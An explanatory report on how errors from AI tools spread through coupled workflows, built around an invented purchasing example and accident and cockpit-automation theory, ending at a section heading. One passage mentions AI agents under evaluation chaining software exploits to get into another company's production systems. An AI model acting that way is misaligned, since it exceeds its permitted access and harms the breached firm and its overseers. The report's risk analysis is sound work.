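# How errors from AI tools spread through connected workflows: speed, scale and tight coupling

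## What happens to an AI output after it is produced

Most of what AI tools produce at work is used in further work. A tool writes a summary or fills in a figure, and then a colleague copies it into a report, a program stores it in a database, or another AI system acts on it. A workflow is a series of such steps, in which people or software use what earlier steps produced. Everything after a given step is downstream of it, including other organisations that reuse its output.

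AI tools make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a table, dropping the word "not" or confusing two firms with similar names. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, also hallucinate, meaning they present false content as fact, usually as fluently as they state correct answers.

In this report, the first error is the wrong output itself, and the downstream effect is the decisions, orders and further documents that follow from it. A tool that errs once in 10,000 outputs can still cost a firm a great deal if that one output goes straight into a signed contract, while an error-prone tool may cost only the wages of the clerk who corrects its output every morning. This report is about the downstream effect; why models err, and how often, has a large literature of its own.

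### An invented purchasing workflow

Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from many suppliers, who send it price lists, delivery notices and letters. An AI tool summarises 2,000 of these records a day, giving the part, the price, the delivery time and any changes. Software loads the summaries into a purchasing system the same day. Once a week, the system compiles them into a report for managers. With a five-day week, each report draws on 10,000 summaries. After managers read the report, human buyers place the large orders and an AI agent places routine reorders.

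Now let one summary be wrong. The supplier's letter gives a delivery time of 21 days, and the summary gives 12.

A manager who reads "12 days" may remember that this supplier has never delivered anything in under three weeks. Such background knowledge can catch errors nobody foresaw, without anyone having to design a check. But it only helps if the manager sees the figure. A weekly report on 10,000 summaries mostly contains totals and averages, which don't show individual figures like the 12.

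Software that loads the summary as data checks its form. It might require a whole number between 1 and 365 in the delivery field, and it will apply that rule the same way to every summary. The word "unknown" would fail the test, but 12 would pass even if it were wrong, because it is a plausible delivery time. The check therefore stops crude errors but lets plausible ones through, and hallucinated figures are very often plausible. Once loaded, the number looks the same as one that a careful clerk typed in.

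The remaining route is through an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with software tools (functions it can call) instead of only producing text. According to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent also makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes and works "with little to no human oversight". Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts the tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file, an inbox or a bank balance. An agent with only perception and reasoning tools can still mislead its user, but it can't take actions such as placing an order.

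The natural checks on an agent come mostly from outside, such as when an order exceeds a spending limit or the supplier replies that 12 days is impossible. An agent can also compare the figure with past orders, if someone has set it up to do so. But a supplier's reply comes after the order has gone out, so correcting the error means undoing something. An agent that has gone wrong early may also carry on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems still struggled with in February 2026.

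Real workflows mix these routes, and the human one tends to shrink for an economic reason. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps. In their example, a data scientist has an AI system fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report. The first two outputs feed directly into the next AI step, and the scientist reviews only the draft. The firm therefore checks once per chain, however long the chain is. Adding another AI step requires no extra checking, while giving that step to a person creates another point at which someone must check the work. A firm may then give the step to AI even where a person would do it better in isolation.

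Demirer and colleagues also report that AI-executed steps sit next to each other in data on American occupations. That evidence is suggestive at best, because the order of the steps came from a GPT model, not from observing actual workplaces. The theoretical point seems sound to me, but it assumes that the person at the end of the chain can tell a good result from a bad one, and a manager who has a tidy weekly report without the supplier letter often can't.

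### Speed, scale and coupling

Speed is how soon an output reaches the next step. A text message to the wrong person arrives before the sender notices the mistake, but someone who puts a letter in the out-tray can take it back until the mail is collected.

Scale is the number of times one output is used. If a cookbook misprints a teaspoon of salt as a tablespoon, the error reaches every kitchen with a copy.

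Coupling is how strongly one step depends on the step before it. A traveller with five minutes to change trains will miss the connection if the first train runs ten minutes late, but a traveller with half an hour will still catch it. Steps are tightly coupled when there is so little time, slack or choice between them that a fault in one quickly affects the next.

Speed, scale and tight coupling are separate properties, though people often run them together, perhaps because bad accidents tend to have all three. The cookbook error spreads widely but slowly, and a cook who tastes the soup can rescue it. The missed train involves tight coupling but harms only one traveller. The stray text message is fast but may lead to nothing.

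In the purchasing workflow, the AI tool mainly changes speed and scale. A clerk handling 40 records a day would need 50 working days to summarise what the tool summarises in one. The clerk's mistakes would also vary, while a tool that misreads one supplier's date format may misread it in every letter from that supplier. Tight coupling, which is one half of the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, depends more on how the firm has arranged the work around the tool. If a buyer confirms each delivery time before ordering, the wrong figure of 12 does little harm. If the agent reorders as soon as stock falls below a reorder level based on the delivery time in the system, the same error leads to an order that comes nine days too late.

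### Slack, delay, reversibility and provenance

Slack is spare time, stock, staff or alternatives that let a process absorb a fault. A three-week reserve of the part, or a second supplier who can deliver tomorrow, would make the error about delivery times harmless. Slack costs money every day and is rarely needed, so it is easy to cut.

Detection delay is the time between when an error is made and when someone discovers it. Here, a manager with a good memory might catch the error quickly, or it might go unnoticed until the parts fail to arrive. The delay matters most when the cause of the error persists. If the tool has begun to misread a common format, each further working day adds as many as 2,000 summaries that someone will have to recheck, along with anything people have done based on them.

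Reversibility is how fully someone can undo a step, and how much money and effort that takes. A clerk can correct a data field in seconds, and a buyer may be able to cancel an order until the supplier ships it, but nobody can recover the time lost when a factory stands idle for a week.

Anthropic, which sells AI agents, examined its customers' tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications, and the company acknowledges that it sees the calls in isolation and can't tell how they add up. That matters here because an edit to a database is presumably reversible as a single action, but if 30 orders have gone out because of it, restoring the old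 value doesn't recall them.

To recall them, someone has to know which orders used the value. Provenance is the record of where a statement or figure came from and how it was produced. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing", which others can use to judge its reliability. With good provenance, a buyer who doubts the 12 can trace it back to the supplier's letter and forward to every report and order that relied on the summary. Without it, the buyer corrects one field and the error remains in the copies.

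### How far AI tools sit inside business processes

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on who conducts the survey and whom they ask. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share that did stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. It had risen to 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that reprints the Bureau's series. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six surveys, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated from the Bureau's data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

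In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures reported in The Brussels Times article *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. They most commonly used it to analyse written language, which is roughly what the hypothetical purchasing tool does.

Surveys of executives find far higher rates of AI use than the Census Bureau does. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior managers at about 6,000 firms in four countries. The Japanese technology site @IT reported in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) that 69% of the firms used some AI technology, as did 78% of the American ones. The Bureau found 18% in roughly the same months. Part of the gap arises because the Bureau's headline share counts every business equally, regardless of size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) show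 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that weighting by employment raises the 18% to 32%. Most of the gap remains, and it presumably comes from differences in who answered and what they counted as use. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the Bureau's survey in that period, so its figures deserve some caution too.

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) defines a firm's use of AI as applying it in at least one function, and integration as making it part of recurring processes. Errors travel through recurring processes, so the rate of integration matters more here than the rate of use, and it is lower. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that 11% of these large American companies had AI deeply integrated into their business processes in 2025, and that another 10% used it in producing goods or delivering services. The two groups together made up 5% in 2022.

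Most firms use AI less extensively than the invented manufacturer. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of AI-using firms had it in three or fewer business functions, and that sourcing, which includes purchasing, was among the functions least likely to have it. Two thirds of AI-using firms used it only to assist with tasks, not to replace any. In a survey of small-business workers by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the pollster Ipsos, 26% of those who used AI used it for recurring tasks and 6% used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement, MH&L News reported in *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. A person therefore probably still sees most AI output at work.

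AI text enters workflows where no manager has approved it. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, up from 33% in August 2024, according to survey data in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Bonney and colleagues note that workers sometimes use it where their firm has not formally adopted it. Such a firm is unlikely to have any record of where the results came from. Agents are also getting more tools that take actions. Stein tracked public agent tools and estimated that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. He measured downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the shares in purchasing departments may be quite different.

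### The kinds of evidence

No study follows errors from a first wrong summary to the last order, so the evidence comes from separate kinds of research. Two theories from accident research, one about complex industrial plants and one about airline cockpits, suggest which features of a system make errors hard to foresee and to stop. Researchers can use simple mathematical models to calculate how far an error would spread, given how many later steps use an output and how often they correct it. Experiments can measure some of those quantities. Researchers have planted or traced errors in chains of AI steps to see whether later steps repair them, and have given people faulty AI output to see how often they notice the errors.

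Operating records and surveys show what happens in ordinary work, including how long errors stay hidden, though only for errors that someone eventually found. Studies of shared models and suppliers provide evidence on whether separate organisations are likely to fail together. Investigated cases trace an error's whole path in detail, but they cover only events serious enough to be investigated and don't show how common such events are. Tests of remedies examine what a delay, a limit or an added check prevents, and what drawbacks it has.

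## Theory from accident research: normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), Charles Perrow argued that some technical systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He reached this view by studying the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the control room's instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, 2026).

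In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow counted four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced accurate but misleading readings. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had learned to do, and this made things worse. More than half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong.

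### Why Perrow thinks some accidents are unavoidable

He starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all fail. Engineers therefore add safeguards such as alarms, backups and reserves, which handle most single failures. Occasionally, however, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated, which gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the parts are also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone has worked out what is happening.

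Planning ahead doesn't solve this, probably because there are too many possible combinations of failures to test them all. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three, though most of these are probably harmless.

Perrow calls the result a system accident, or a normal accident. He uses "normal" because such accidents follow from the system's structure, though he thinks they are rare. He thinks far more accidents come from the preventable failure of a single component. He doesn't count Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes.

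Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that are hard to see at the time. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can turn up in a seemingly unrelated part of the plant. Perrow calls the opposite of interactive complexity "linear". An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

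The other property is tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so people can't isolate the damage when one part gives way, though they can understand what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since colleagues can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. PSNet, the patient-safety site of an American health agency, defines a process as tightly coupled if it has to finish within a certain period once it has started. On that definition, it counts hospitals as the only tightly coupled healthcare organisations.

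### The marks of each property in a purchasing workflow

Perrow lists signs of each property. He had physical plants in mind, so a few of the signs need adapting for office work. The table applies these signs to the invented purchasing workflow, assuming the manufacturer has automated as much of it as it can.

| Perrow's mark | In the purchasing workflow |
|---|---|
| **Complex interactions** | |
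| Parts close together | The summarising tool, the database and the ordering agent run on one cloud account, so a fault in the account affects all three. |
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several others) | One delivery-time field feeds the weekly report, the reorder level and the production plan. |
| Interconnected subsystems | Production planners work from the purchasing department's data. |
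| Limited substitutions | No other tool is ready to take over 2,000 records a day. |
| Feedback loops | Today's figures become the history against which software judges tomorrow's. |
| Multiple, interacting controls | A plausibility check, a spending limit and a reorder rule each change what the others have to deal with. |
| Indirect information | Managers see totals of summaries, not the suppliers' letters. |
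| Limited understanding | Nobody can fully explain why the model wrote 12 instead of 21. |
| **Tight coupling** | |
| No delays possible | The agent orders as soon as stock falls below the reorder level. |
| Fixed sequence | The software always loads a summary before anyone reads it. |
| Only one method | The agent can work only from the figure in the database. |
| Little slack | Stocks are low, and no one has time set aside for rechecking. |
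| Only planned buffers | No clerk happens to glance at the letter, so the only checks are the ones someone programmed. |
| Only planned substitutions | If a part is late, the agent can turn only to suppliers already on its list. |

Most firms are far from this version. If clerks still file the letters and a buyer confirms each delivery time, the workflow is mostly linear and loosely coupled. Three common changes make it less linear and more tightly coupled.

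Automatic loading mainly tightens the coupling. A clerk who loads the summaries each afternoon can hold back a bad batch or skip one supplier, but a program that loads each summary as it arrives leaves no time for either.

Removing a review affects both properties. When the buyer confirms an order, the process pauses and someone sees the original letter. Without that step, orders go out sooner and everyone left in the workflow has only indirect information.

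A shared database adds complexity even if it doesn't speed anything up. Production planners who take delivery times from it come to depend on the summarising tool, possibly without knowing the tool exists.

Even after all three changes, a wrong 12 that leads to a late order is a component-failure accident in Perrow's terms, because one part failed and the error followed a foreseeable path. A system accident would require more. Suppose the tool has been misreading one supplier's new letter format for a month, so the database now holds a run of 12s. To catch errors, the firm adds a program that flags any delivery time far from the supplier's recent average. Then the supplier sends one letter in the old format, which the tool correctly reads as 21 days. The new program flags the 21 and a clerk changes it to 12, so the safeguard has removed the only correct figure in the database. As at Three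 Mile Island, the warning is accurate but misleading, and the person who responds to it acts as instructed.

Perrow argues that safeguards can add complexity, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. One of his examples is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, which nearly melted down in 1966. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

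Perrow also sees a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complex systems need local discretion, because only the people close to the work can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to have both. The clerk in the example might know that 21 days is right for this supplier and need permission to ignore the flag. But an agent that orders within minutes needs rules fixed in advance, and these can't allow for what each clerk knows.

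### Applications to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He treats them as complex mostly because they are opaque. When an AI system gives a bad result, the cause may be a faulty sensor, biased training data or hostile input, and operators may be unable to tell which. They may also miss the near misses that other industries learn from, because nobody knows what one would look like. He treats AI applications as tightly coupled because they act quickly, and his main examples are trading and warfare. He also extends Perrow's point about safeguards to AI. Monitoring software and automatic fail-safes can fail silently, and users may trust a system more because it has them.

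Maas allowed an exception for cases where a human organisation has to act on the output, because the organisation slows everything down. A lot of office work fits this description. His example is software that informs prison sentences. Its biases are a real problem, but courts act slowly enough that people have some chance of spotting errors. He thought a human in the loop could contain errors fairly well in such settings. But the exception depends on the organisation being a bottleneck, and firms often buy AI tools to remove bottlenecks.

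Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, kept Perrow's two properties and added availability and incompleteness. They use "availability" to mean that almost anyone can get an AI model, whereas few organisations can build a reactor. They use "incompleteness" to mean that AI systems usually work only up to some measured level of performance, which may drop when the data change, and they ask whether people would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time.

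Both additions seem useful, because they change the numbers in Perrow's argument. Incompleteness makes the first failure routine. A tool that errs once in 10,000 outputs gives the manufacturer about one wrong summary a week, so the open question is whether anything else will combine with it. Availability multiplies the places where that can happen. If a dangerous combination came up once in 10,000 system-years, an industry with 400 reactors would see one about every 25 years, while 100,000 firms with similar workflows would see ten a year. (The odds here are invented, and a late order is not a meltdown.)

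Their historical argument is weaker. They present Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow did not consider it a system accident.

In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues judged AI to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because "Few systems pipe models together." They saw exceptions, such as voice assistants with access to a credit card, which children had used to order toys. They expected coupling to tighten as developers joined language models to other systems. They also noted that older translation programs worked in separate steps with checks in between, while a newer one does everything inside a single neural network. This change affects both complexity and coupling, because it leaves fewer links between programs but also removes the places where someone could catch an error.

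Their judgement is now out of date for software development, where AI agents commonly use tools that change files and run programs. Most of the agent tools in Stein's download counts were for software development. In other fields the judgement still partly holds, because most firms that use AI use it only to assist people. Links can also arise that nobody designed. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation chained several software exploits and got into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

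Researchers have begun to treat coupling between agents as a risk in its own right. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "Strong Coupling" as a condition in which agents are so close and so similar that errors spread faster. The main cause it gives is that agents rely on other agents even when those agents' actions do harm. Perrow's idea of coupling is different because it concerns time and alternatives. Two agents with a day's pause between them are loosely coupled in his sense, but the pause does not help if the second agent never checks the first agent's work. Similarly, Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car with a language model should show a screen asking the user to confirm each operation, but this loosens the coupling only if the user reads the screen.

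Coupling between organisations may be looser than it looks. Perrow drew this lesson from the year 2000, when many people feared that computer date errors would set off failures around the world. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated. Extensive repairs beforehand and widespread vigilance had helped. He concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems such as a plant or an aircraft, which may have only loose links to other systems. By that reasoning, the manufacturer's purchasing system is more likely to have a normal accident than its whole supply chain.

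### Organisations with good safety records

Some hazardous organisations have very few accidents, and from the late 1980s a group of researchers tried to find out why. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the management of utility grids and fire-fighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. By their account, such organisations agree that safety matters as much as performance, learn carefully from incidents, duplicate equipment and staff, and combine central with local control. Combining the two kinds of control, if it works, resolves Perrow's dilemma. On an aircraft carrier, for example, orders come down a strict chain of command, but the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing.

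Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. The researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which rules out interactive complexity as Perrow defines it. The seaman's authority is also limited to stopping a landing, and doesn't extend to ordering one.

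I find this reply persuasive, and it limits what a firm with AI tools can borrow from the research. The firm can't get close to a complete technical understanding of a language model. It could still borrow the one-way rule by letting any clerk stop an order, but not place one.

In a 1993 study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory and found high-reliability theory inadequate. He added two reasons for pessimism. People in risky organisations have limited capacity to deal with uncertainty, and groups within them have interests that can make training ineffective and distort the lessons they draw from accidents. This summary of Sagan's study comes from Perrow, who had a stake in the comparison because it tested his own theory.

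In *Machine Failing*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, Ding (2024) describes one event of the kind at issue, a false alert in 1979. Someone had loaded a training tape into the missile-warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed in a ground station. The United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that didn't exist. Perrow's supporters can point to the unforeseeable coincidence, and their opponents to the fact that nobody launched a missile.

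### The difficulty of testing the theory

Both sides can use the same event as evidence, which is a problem for Perrow in particular. If normal accidents are inevitable but rare, no period without accidents can refute his theory.

Classifying systems is also largely a matter of judgement. High-reliability researchers treated air traffic control as complex and tightly coupled, while Dulac and colleagues say it is neither. Dulac and colleagues also argue that tight coupling leads to complexity, whereas Perrow treats the two as separate, so he can classify a dam as tightly coupled but linear. Anyone who rates a system only after it has failed will be tempted to rate it as complex.

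Perrow makes a related complaint about accident investigators. When they find conditions A and B at a plant that had an accident, they blame the accident on them, but nobody inspects the plants that had A and B and no accident. The same complaint applies to his own case studies and to collections of AI incidents.

Perrow's best answer is a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker, who found a way to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry. He reports that their results supported and extended the theory. Researchers can count a refinery's pipes and vessels, but it isn't obvious what they would count in a firm where staff paste AI summaries into spreadsheets.

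Applications of Perrow's theory to AI haven't got that far. Bianchi and colleagues placed "Current AI" on his chart as if all AI systems belonged in one place, but coupling is a property of a particular workflow, so two firms can use the same model in workflows that are tightly coupled at one and loosely coupled at the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to an AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions.

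### Leveson's system-safety alternative

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who wrote the 2011 paper with two colleagues, accepts that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but rejects the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Backups add complexity, but engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary parts or decouple the design, which often makes a system simpler. Engineers don't need to foresee every accident. A ship's designer, for example, can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

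This is a little unfair to Perrow, whose 2001 entry recommends decoupling. He says, for instance, that there is no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of a nuclear plant. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cost. Perrow believes that firms choose tight coupling because it is efficient and will be slow to give it up, while Leveson and her co-authors think that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. For office work, Leveson's side seems stronger to me, because changing when a program loads a file is much cheaper than moving a fuel pool.

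Their other, more fundamental objection is that Perrow assumes accidents begin with failures, but some happen when every part works. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal. The software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both did what their designers had specified. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and making each component more reliable doesn't ensure it.

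Researchers have applied this approach to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) drew seven lessons for AI from system safety's experience with automation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's work to separate linear from non-linear paths to harm. For the non-linear paths, it recommends techniques such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method from system safety.

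Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the approach most fully. They argue that benchmark scores, alignment training and robustness tests can't establish that a deployed system is safe, because they concern only the model, which is one component of it. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of past treatment as a measure of how ill a patient was. Black patients had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but missed this flaw in their chosen measure, which more accurate cost predictions wouldn't have fixed.

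### Known flaws that nobody fixed

Kroll and colleagues also dispute that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions. They say that when investigators look closely, they usually find that people knew about the hazard but didn't act, for social, political or economic reasons. Barkett and colleagues explain how this happens in organisations, using the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance". A practice breaks a safety norm, nothing bad follows, and after enough repetitions people see it as normal. In Barkett and colleagues' reading of Three Mile Island, staff had dealt with years of minor anomalies through informal workarounds, which became standard practice. They see this as complementing Perrow's account, not refuting it. An example in the purchasing workflow would be a buyer who skips one confirmation on a busy day and, after some uneventful months, skips them all.

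The most detailed evidence comes from Ding's study of military software. During the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. The Patriot's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but Ding argues that this wasn't a normal accident, because people understood the cause and could have removed it.

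He traces similar histories in three other cases:

- In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew had reported the climbing aircraft as descending. Their display didn't show the rate of change in altitude, although an engineer had fought for that feature during development.
- In 2003 three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in Iraq were friendly-fire incidents. Its trouble telling friend from foe had already surfaced in training exercises.
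- In 2017 the USS McCain hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. Sailors had disliked the ship's touch-screen steering enough to disable it regularly.

Ding blames a development process in which users try the software only at the end, when changes are expensive. He contrasts this with the flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with its users and resolved an outage with fixes made within 12 hours.

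He concedes that Perrow is partly right. One of the fatal Patriot incidents involved false missile tracks that appeared when several radars followed the same aircraft, a problem that would have been hard to discover in development. Four American cases, only one of them a success, also can't show how often accidents have known causes.

A defender of Perrow could add that people can know about a flaw without knowing that it will matter. Dulac and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components and over 3,000 waivers, which allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved. Investigators will usually find the cause of an accident somewhere on a list that long. Ding partly avoids this hindsight problem in the Vincennes case because he draws on government auditors who had finished their interviews before the airliner was shot down. But those auditors had also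 produced a long list of limitations.

Both explanations can also apply to the same accident. Ding notes that armed forces sometimes end up with complex, tightly coupled software because of poor development. In the purchasing workflow, buyers may have complained for weeks that the tool misreads one supplier's letters, but nobody had dealt with the complaint and automatic loading kept sending the wrong figures to the agent.

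## Theory from cockpit research: automation surprises

The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs and software worked as designed. Research on airline cockpits deals with a related problem in systems that people supervise. Automation can do what its designers intended and still leave its operators with a wrong idea of what it is doing, which they then act on.

### The work that automation leaves to people

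Much of this research builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is often an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest cases.

Automation also takes away the practice operators need for taking over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched screens for years may have become a novice again. They also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for it. Because people take over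 when the process is already behaving oddly, they need more skill than usual.

Watching for faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if a firm uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

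*AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary, applies Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* to office work that AI agents do under human supervision. In the invented purchasing workflow, a clerk who summarised 40 letters a day would learn which suppliers were always late. If the clerk handles only the letters the tool rejects, they see the worst scans and the oddest contracts but not the ordinary letters that show what is normal. The clerk can still check a summary by comparing a figure with the letter, which might take 30 seconds, but doing this for 2,000 summaries a day would take almost 17 hours.

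Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Strauch's later assessment credits her with foreseeing problems that later caused accidents. The experimental evidence is more mixed. One later model predicts that more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails, but realistic simulations with professional operators have not supported this prediction.

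### Surprises on the flight deck

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings studied how pilots worked with the computers that had taken over much of the flying. These computers had many modes, settings that change how a machine responds to the same input, as Caps Lock does on a keyboard. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, point out that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

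Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would notice a wrong mode. Twelve working airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator at MIT. They used flight path angle mode, which holds a chosen slope, and monitored the approach on a head-up display and the instruments below it. During one approach, an experimenter triggered vertical speed mode instead, which holds a rate of descent, and the aircraft sank quickly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots didn't detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft strayed significantly.

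With so few pilots, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. Because the experimenter made the error, the study shows how hard it was to notice, not how often pilots select the wrong mode themselves.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) examined how pilots worked with the flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along a programmed route. They combined a study of operational experience with an experiment. They found that pilots became good at standard operations, but even those with considerable airline experience had trouble following what the system was doing in certain situations and had gaps in their understanding of how it worked. Sarter and Woods thought that opaque interfaces partly caused these problems.

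Woods and Sarter use "automation surprise" for an event in which the automation does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Pilots facing this problem asked what the system was doing, what it would do next, why it had done something and how they had got into a particular mode.

A surprise usually starts with a small mismatch, when a pilot makes a wrong entry or the system changes mode by itself because of its internal logic and sensor readings. The crew miss this on the displays and notice only later, when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. They can only start to recover then, and there may not be enough time left.

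According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Feedback can be weak even when the information is available. The aircraft displayed their current mode, but one pilot said that changes could creep in unless you stared at the display.

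Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot may correct for the uneven lift until it reaches its limit. The crew then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human co-pilot would probably have mentioned that it was getting harder to fly straight. Bainbridge had noticed the same effect in industrial plants, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

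Misunderstandings can also begin in the data. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into terrain near Cali, Colombia. Learmount reported for the aviation site FlightGlobal that one key cause was that the flight computer and the navigation charts named waypoints differently. A purchasing database can have the same problem if one supplier counts delivery time from the order and another from its confirmation.

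Most automation surprises do no harm. Woods and Sarter found that pilots' expertise usually made up for awkward design, and that accidents also required other conditions, such as fatigue or an unusual flight. After an accident, some designers said the equipment had performed as designed and blamed the pilots, while other people blamed automation in general. Woods and Sarter reject both explanations and treat these accidents as failures of coordination between people and machines. The disagreement has lasted, and in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) contrasts an account based on the individual pilot's thinking with one based on how people and equipment make sense of events together.

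### Strong, silent and wrong

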